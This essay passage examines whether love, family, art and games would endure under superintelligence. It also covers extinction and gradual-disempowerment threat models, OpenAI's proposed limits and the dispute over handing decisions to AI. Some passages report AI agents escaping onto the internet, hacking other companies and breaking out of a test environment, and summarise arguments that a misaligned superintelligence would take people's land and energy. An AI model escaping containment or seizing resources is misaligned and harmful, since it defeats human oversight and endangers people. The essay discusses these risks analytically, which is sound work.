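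The example shows that a discovery can matter even if someone else made it first. People still needed Fleming because the alien never gave them penicillin. The example is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a superintelligent system would both make the discovery and supply the drug, so nobody would need a human scientist to save them.

Lederman accepts that there would be this further loss, because he thinks that serving others, by which he means doing work that meets their important needs, is good in itself. Karl Marx went further in his notebooks of 1844. He argued that people come to recognise themselves in others by producing what others need, and that they can fully realise their nature only in this way. Marx would therefore say that people without such work had lost part of what makes them human, whereas Williams thinks they would have less reason to form bonds.

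Lederman responds to Marx by pointing out how bad most work is. He describes Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in China who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. Luo gave up, cycled to Tibet and back, and took to reading philosophy and doing as he pleased. His 2021 post, "Lying Flat is Justice", went viral among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away your chance to be a hero.

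That reply is convincing about disease, since no decent doctor wants people to stay ill so that she can treat them, but less so about milder kinds of need. A grandfather teaching his grandson to fish isn't glad that the boy didn't know how, but he may still be sad if a machine has already taught the boy everything.

Lederman concludes that people can reasonably grieve for something even when the world is better without it. His wife's family comes from an Alpine valley where local dialects once had words for every stage in preparing chestnuts. The young people no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people miss that way of life but don't want to return to it, because they couldn't be sure of a meal then. Lederman expects people like himself, who were brought up to take pride in being needed, to find losing that hard, but he expects their children to manage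 well. He thinks love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for the loss.

But this assumes that love and friendship would stay as rich if people no longer helped each other much. If Williams is right, some of what Lederman counts as compensation would shrink along with the work.

Bostrom is also hopeful, and he questions whether a meaningful life has to be useful. He reads the philosopher Thaddeus Metz as saying that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which nobody could do if machines made all human effort redundant. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to be a good person who loves and appreciates what is good. A grandmother who can no longer do anything for her family, but delights in them, seems to have a meaningful life. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, reviewing *Deep Utopia*, finds the view plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it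 against rival theories or explain how to weigh lost meaning against the new pleasures.

### A life of games

People might find purpose in tasks they set themselves. In the 1970s, the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there. The rule makes the task harder for no practical reason, but without it there would be no golf. Suits thought that people whose every need was met could build their lives around such activities. Lederman prefers to call them "artificial projects", because they include things like walking to the South Pole.

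In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that "work is bad for most people most of the time" and that we should hurry to make humans obsolete at it. He considers whether people should merge with machines to stay useful, but prefers a future of games, where they could still develop skills, achieve things and make friends.

A better machine doesn't ruin a game the way it ruins a job. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that you can already take a helicopter up Everest, yet climbers still feel proud of getting there on foot. But some people care about more than the challenge. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, later retired because, even if he became the best human player, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated".

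Games could also give people a reason to need each other. A bridge player needs three others, and a football team needs its goalkeeper to turn up. A machine could fill in for a missing player, but the players can make a rule against it. Bostrom suggests a similar idea, the "gift of purpose", in which a friend arranges to need something that only you can do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of someone who pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, and calls it a little gimmicky. A man asking his sister to sing at his wedding would be less gimmicky, because he wants her voice for reasons other than giving her a purpose.

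Astral Codex Ten also doubts that sport would survive a complete understanding of the human body. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows who has hidden talent or which training works best. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years, there would be little point in watching you try. And if people could buy new bodies, the richest competitor might always win.

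The title character of Suits's book *The Grasshopper* has a different fear, that people in utopia would come to think a life of mere games wasn't worth living. They would persuade themselves that hand-built houses were better than those the computers made and that scientific problems solved long ago needed solving again, and eventually they would ban the computers. Although Suits was writing about an imaginary world, this is a plausible guess about how people would behave if they had grown up wanting others to need them.

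### Results, effort and presence

A machine can replace a person completely only where the result is all that matters.

| What a woman wants | What it takes | Could a better machine provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cure for her mother's cancer | Only the result | Yes, and she should let it |
| To climb a mountain | Her own effort | No, it would be a different achievement |
| Her brother's forgiveness | Her brother | No, only he can give it |
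| Dinner with her husband | Food, and his company | Only the food |

People often disagree about whether something is valued for the human doing it or for the result. When Lederman wrote that nobody gave up the high jump after the invention of aircraft, a reader, Jason Polak, objected that people watch high jumpers to see a human being jump, whereas they value art for the finished product. Lederman replied that people might change what they value in art and similar activities. The experiments on labelling suggest that many people already care who made a work of art, at least when somebody tells them.

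The strongest support for the constancy claim comes from things that only a particular person can do. If a man has lied to his sister, only she can forgive him, however wise or kind others are. Nobody can keep his promises or apologise for him either. Bostrom gives more examples from religion and family memory. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, we can't build robots to fast for us on Yom Kippur, and if your grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can grant her wish. This holds even if machines are conscious and people adore them.

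Such things take up only a small part of most days, though, and couples spend far more time cooking and driving than forgiving each other. They also have things to forgive largely because they rely on each other. A husband can let his wife down by forgetting to collect their daughter from school, but not if a self-driving car collects her every day. By turning up when it matters, year after year, he shows his wife that she can trust him. If it never matters whether he turns up, she may love him just as much but have fewer ways of finding out whether she can depend on him.

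Some couples might choose to keep depending on each other, cooking for each other every night instead of using their kitchen robot. But when one of them is ill, both will know that the robot could make the soup. To really need each other, people might have to live where such help isn't available. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without utopian technology, where a climber who falls into a crevasse can't summon a rescue. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if the dying climber changes his mind and calls for help, and whether it should be legal to create a place where nobody would come. Members of a family that moved to such a place would need each other again, but the children would face dangers they hadn't chosen.

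## What political and economic conditions does ordinary life depend on?

A family that moved to a place without advanced machines would still need land to live on and a government willing to leave it alone. The constancy claim usually takes for granted that people will survive superintelligence, keep control over their societies, have something to live on and be free to turn down AI they don't want. Each of these assumptions has serious critics, including some of the people building the technology.

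### Survival

Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, has written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, go further in *The Problem* (2025). They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that AI won't stop improving when it reaches the human level, and that superintelligent systems will pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones. A system with the wrong goals that could outwit everybody would have little reason to leave people the land and energy they need.

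Their critics mostly dispute the step about wrong goals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own agents got out onto the internet in 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. This is good evidence that developers can't fully control what they train, though those agents were far from able to kill everyone.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Companies may well gain from seeming to make something so powerful, but that can't explain why the Institute, which wants to stop them, believes the story too. Teslo (2026), who criticizes the mood in San Francisco in *Handing over humanity*, still thinks the fear there is sincere. Many people she meets put the chance of extinction at 10% or higher. Someone who accepts 10%, and is 90%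 sure that family life will continue if people survive, should be only 81% sure overall that it will continue.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their societies slowly, even if every AI system does what its users ask. Dan Williams thinks people form bonds partly because they are useful to each other, and Kulveit and colleagues similarly think that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them.

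A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so it has reason to build schools and to avoid enraging the families its soldiers come from. A policeman can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Culture depends on people too, because a custom that ruins the communities that follow it tends to die out with them.

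If AI did the work, guarded the streets and wrote the songs, all of these pressures would weaken. People could still vote and shop, but a government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

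Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a worse outcome. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say over where their society is going. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing while their cultures remain marginal. Families might notice little change, and so have little reason to object. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Family life, art and personal relationships could therefore stay much the same for many years and then change.

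One reply is that governments already look after people they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, few of whom will ever work or fight again. Norway became a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one since. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income from foreign companies.

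These cases are only partly reassuring, because pensioners have working children whom the state still needs, and Norway also still needs its workers. Every government so far has needed more than a small fraction of its citizens.

People may also act before they lose their influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI would keep improving without interruption while people lost power. A public that feels it is losing out can vote to slow AI development, and there are already signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community. AI might even help people govern themselves, as *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes. Kulveit and colleagues, however, expect companies to use their growing wealth to turn governments and public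 opinion against such resistance. They seem right that people would lose a protection they have always had, but they haven't shown that votes, laws and habits would fail without it.

### OpenAI's call for limits

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more direct way to keep control in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

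Altman was more relaxed in his 2025 essay. He thought that if researchers could get AI to act on what people want over the long term, the next job was to spread its benefits widely. In June 2026, OpenAI still emphasised spreading power widely, though it also said that AI must stay under human control. By November, Altman and Brockman were no longer sure that alignment would be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

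The essay and the statement are compatible, because people might want the same things from life as they do now and still lose the power to arrange their lives around them. But in 2025 Altman mostly predicted that the important things would last, whereas he now thinks people need rules to protect their freedom.

The proposed rules are vague. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Two models with the same score could differ in how well they use tools or carry out long plans, which also affect how hard they are to control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would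 check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a closed test environment. The company also has a commercial reason to want shared rules, which would stop less cautious rivals from overtaking it during such a pause. But until someone sets a limit and decides who will judge whether companies have exceeded it, a company could accept the proposal without changing its plans.

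### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The statement came after weeks of public argument about "handover", the idea that people should let superintelligent AI decide the direction of society. Supporters argue that if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it take charge would lead to more deaths. They often compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

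*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to AI systems. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he had raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he has said there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

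Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with it. Altman called the idea terrible.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks it is often desirable to let AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but he distinguished this from letting it govern. He also said people may want to limit how far AI can build its own successors. He accused other executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and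 free will*).

The Straits Times noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and the more open statements of other Anthropic leaders can reasonably be read as supporting handover. The February remark fits Amodei's distinction fairly well, since a safety-critical decision can be a single task. The idea of AI distributing an economy's resources is harder to reconcile with that distinction, though he never said he wanted it.

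Castro observes that the leaders may disagree less than they seem to. They all say people should govern, while selling systems that take over more and more human work. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most of them know people don't want handover but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence at all.

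If Kulveit and colleagues are right, Amodei's distinction is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose AI first helps to draft a country's laws, then decides which children go to which schools, and later advises judges on which parent should have custody. Each of these tasks might be done better than before. But voters might never be asked to decide whether AI should govern them, and a mother who wanted to challenge the custody ruling might not find anyone who could explain it.

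### An income

People can love each other and make art with very little money. In Harlem in the 1920s, tenants who couldn't pay the rent would hire a pianist, invite the neighbours and charge them at the door. Fats Waller and others played wonderful music at these rent parties, but the hosts held them because they might lose their homes.

Housing, time and security are much harder to keep without money. The number of marriages in the United States fell by about a fifth between 1929 and 1932, as the Depression made couples put off weddings. Many couldn't afford a home together, though they presumably loved each other no less. A mother who works nights and weekends to pay the rent may love her children but see them mostly when they are asleep. If the family has to move every year, the children also lose their friends.

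Superintelligence could make a country far richer and still leave many people in this position. Trammell and Patel expect extreme inequality because most income would go to whoever owns the machines. In his Forethought essay, Trammell says they were especially concerned about inheritance and about a few people gaining most of the influence over the future. If hardly anyone could get rich by working, a young man's prospects would depend on what his parents owned and whom he married, much as in a Jane Austen novel. Relatives would need each other more than they do now, but most people wouldn't call a family close if a daughter avoided quarrelling with her father because she depended on his money.

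Trammell thinks wages may well rise in absolute terms, but that might not be enough if some necessities became scarce. Suppose a family has $40,000 a year and spends $15,000 on housing and energy and $25,000 on everything else, such as clothes and films. AI then cuts the cost of everything else by four-fifths, to $5,000. If AI businesses' demand for land and power triples the cost of housing and energy to $45,000, the family needs $50,000 to live as before and can no longer afford its home.

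A very rich society could easily prevent this if it wanted to. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of its output would equal today's entire economy, so a small tax could support everyone. Money wouldn't create more land near a grandmother's house, but governments could reserve land for homes or limit how much power data centers use.

Governments would have less reason to provide for people whose work they no longer needed. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country has needed educated, healthy workers and enough freedom for science and trade to be strong. Workers could also strike. If machines did all the work, a strike would cost the government nothing, and money spent on a school would add less to national strength than money spent on a data center. Governments might still pay people generously out of principle or because voters insisted, but people would depend on those payments after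 losing much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues add that paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would give the state more economic power over its citizens.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic and egalitarian institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. Carvalho thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Alaska's experience suggests that a public income might not be fully secure even when the people receiving it have jobs and votes. Since 1982, the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, the governor roughly halved the payment because the state was short of money, and Alaska's highest court later ruled that he could.

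### The freedom to say no

Altman expects many people to go on living much as they do now while others "plug in". A family can decide not to buy a household robot. But if the children's school taught through AI tutors, the clinic accepted bookings only from AI agents and the father's employer expected him to do the work of five people with AI, a family that wanted to avoid AI would have to find another school, doctor and job. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to dealing with the courts, where nobody is forced to hire a lawyer but people without one may do badly.

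Friends can also make a technology hard to refuse. In 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked American students about giving up TikTok. On average, the students wanted nearly $60 to leave for a month while their friends stayed, but would have paid almost $30 for everyone to leave together. Many were using it mainly because others did. Similarly, a teenager might dislike AI companions and still use one because her friends plan their weekends and share jokes through theirs. Parents could solve this problem only by acting together.

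The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, have refused some technologies for generations by acting as a community. Each church district, usually of twenty to forty families, decides together what its members may use. Many districts allow a telephone in a shed that several households share, but not in the home. They want neighbours to keep needing each other, which is also why they generally refuse commercial insurance and pay one another's hospital bills. A family that gave up cars alone would be isolated, but because the Amish do without them together, each family has friends and a school within reach of a buggy.

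The Amish way of life takes land, and Amish families are large. Their population doubles about every twenty years, and farmland around older settlements such as Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has become very expensive. Many Amish men now build houses or make furniture for outsiders instead of farming. If superintelligence left those outsiders without wages, or made land much more expensive, the Amish would suffer even if they had never used AI.

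The Amish also needed legal exemptions. In 1961, federal tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay into Social Security. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people four years later. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin couldn't make Amish children attend school after eighth grade. The judges relied on the group's long religious tradition, and said that rejecting modern values for personal reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did, would not have been enough. Secular parents who wanted to keep their children away from AI tutors might therefore have a weaker case.

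Justice William Douglas objected in *Yoder* that the children should have a say, since one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Roughly 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, and those who leave can usually find manual work. A girl who left an AI-free village in a world run by superintelligence might find no work, but the same could be true if her parents had used all the AI they could buy.
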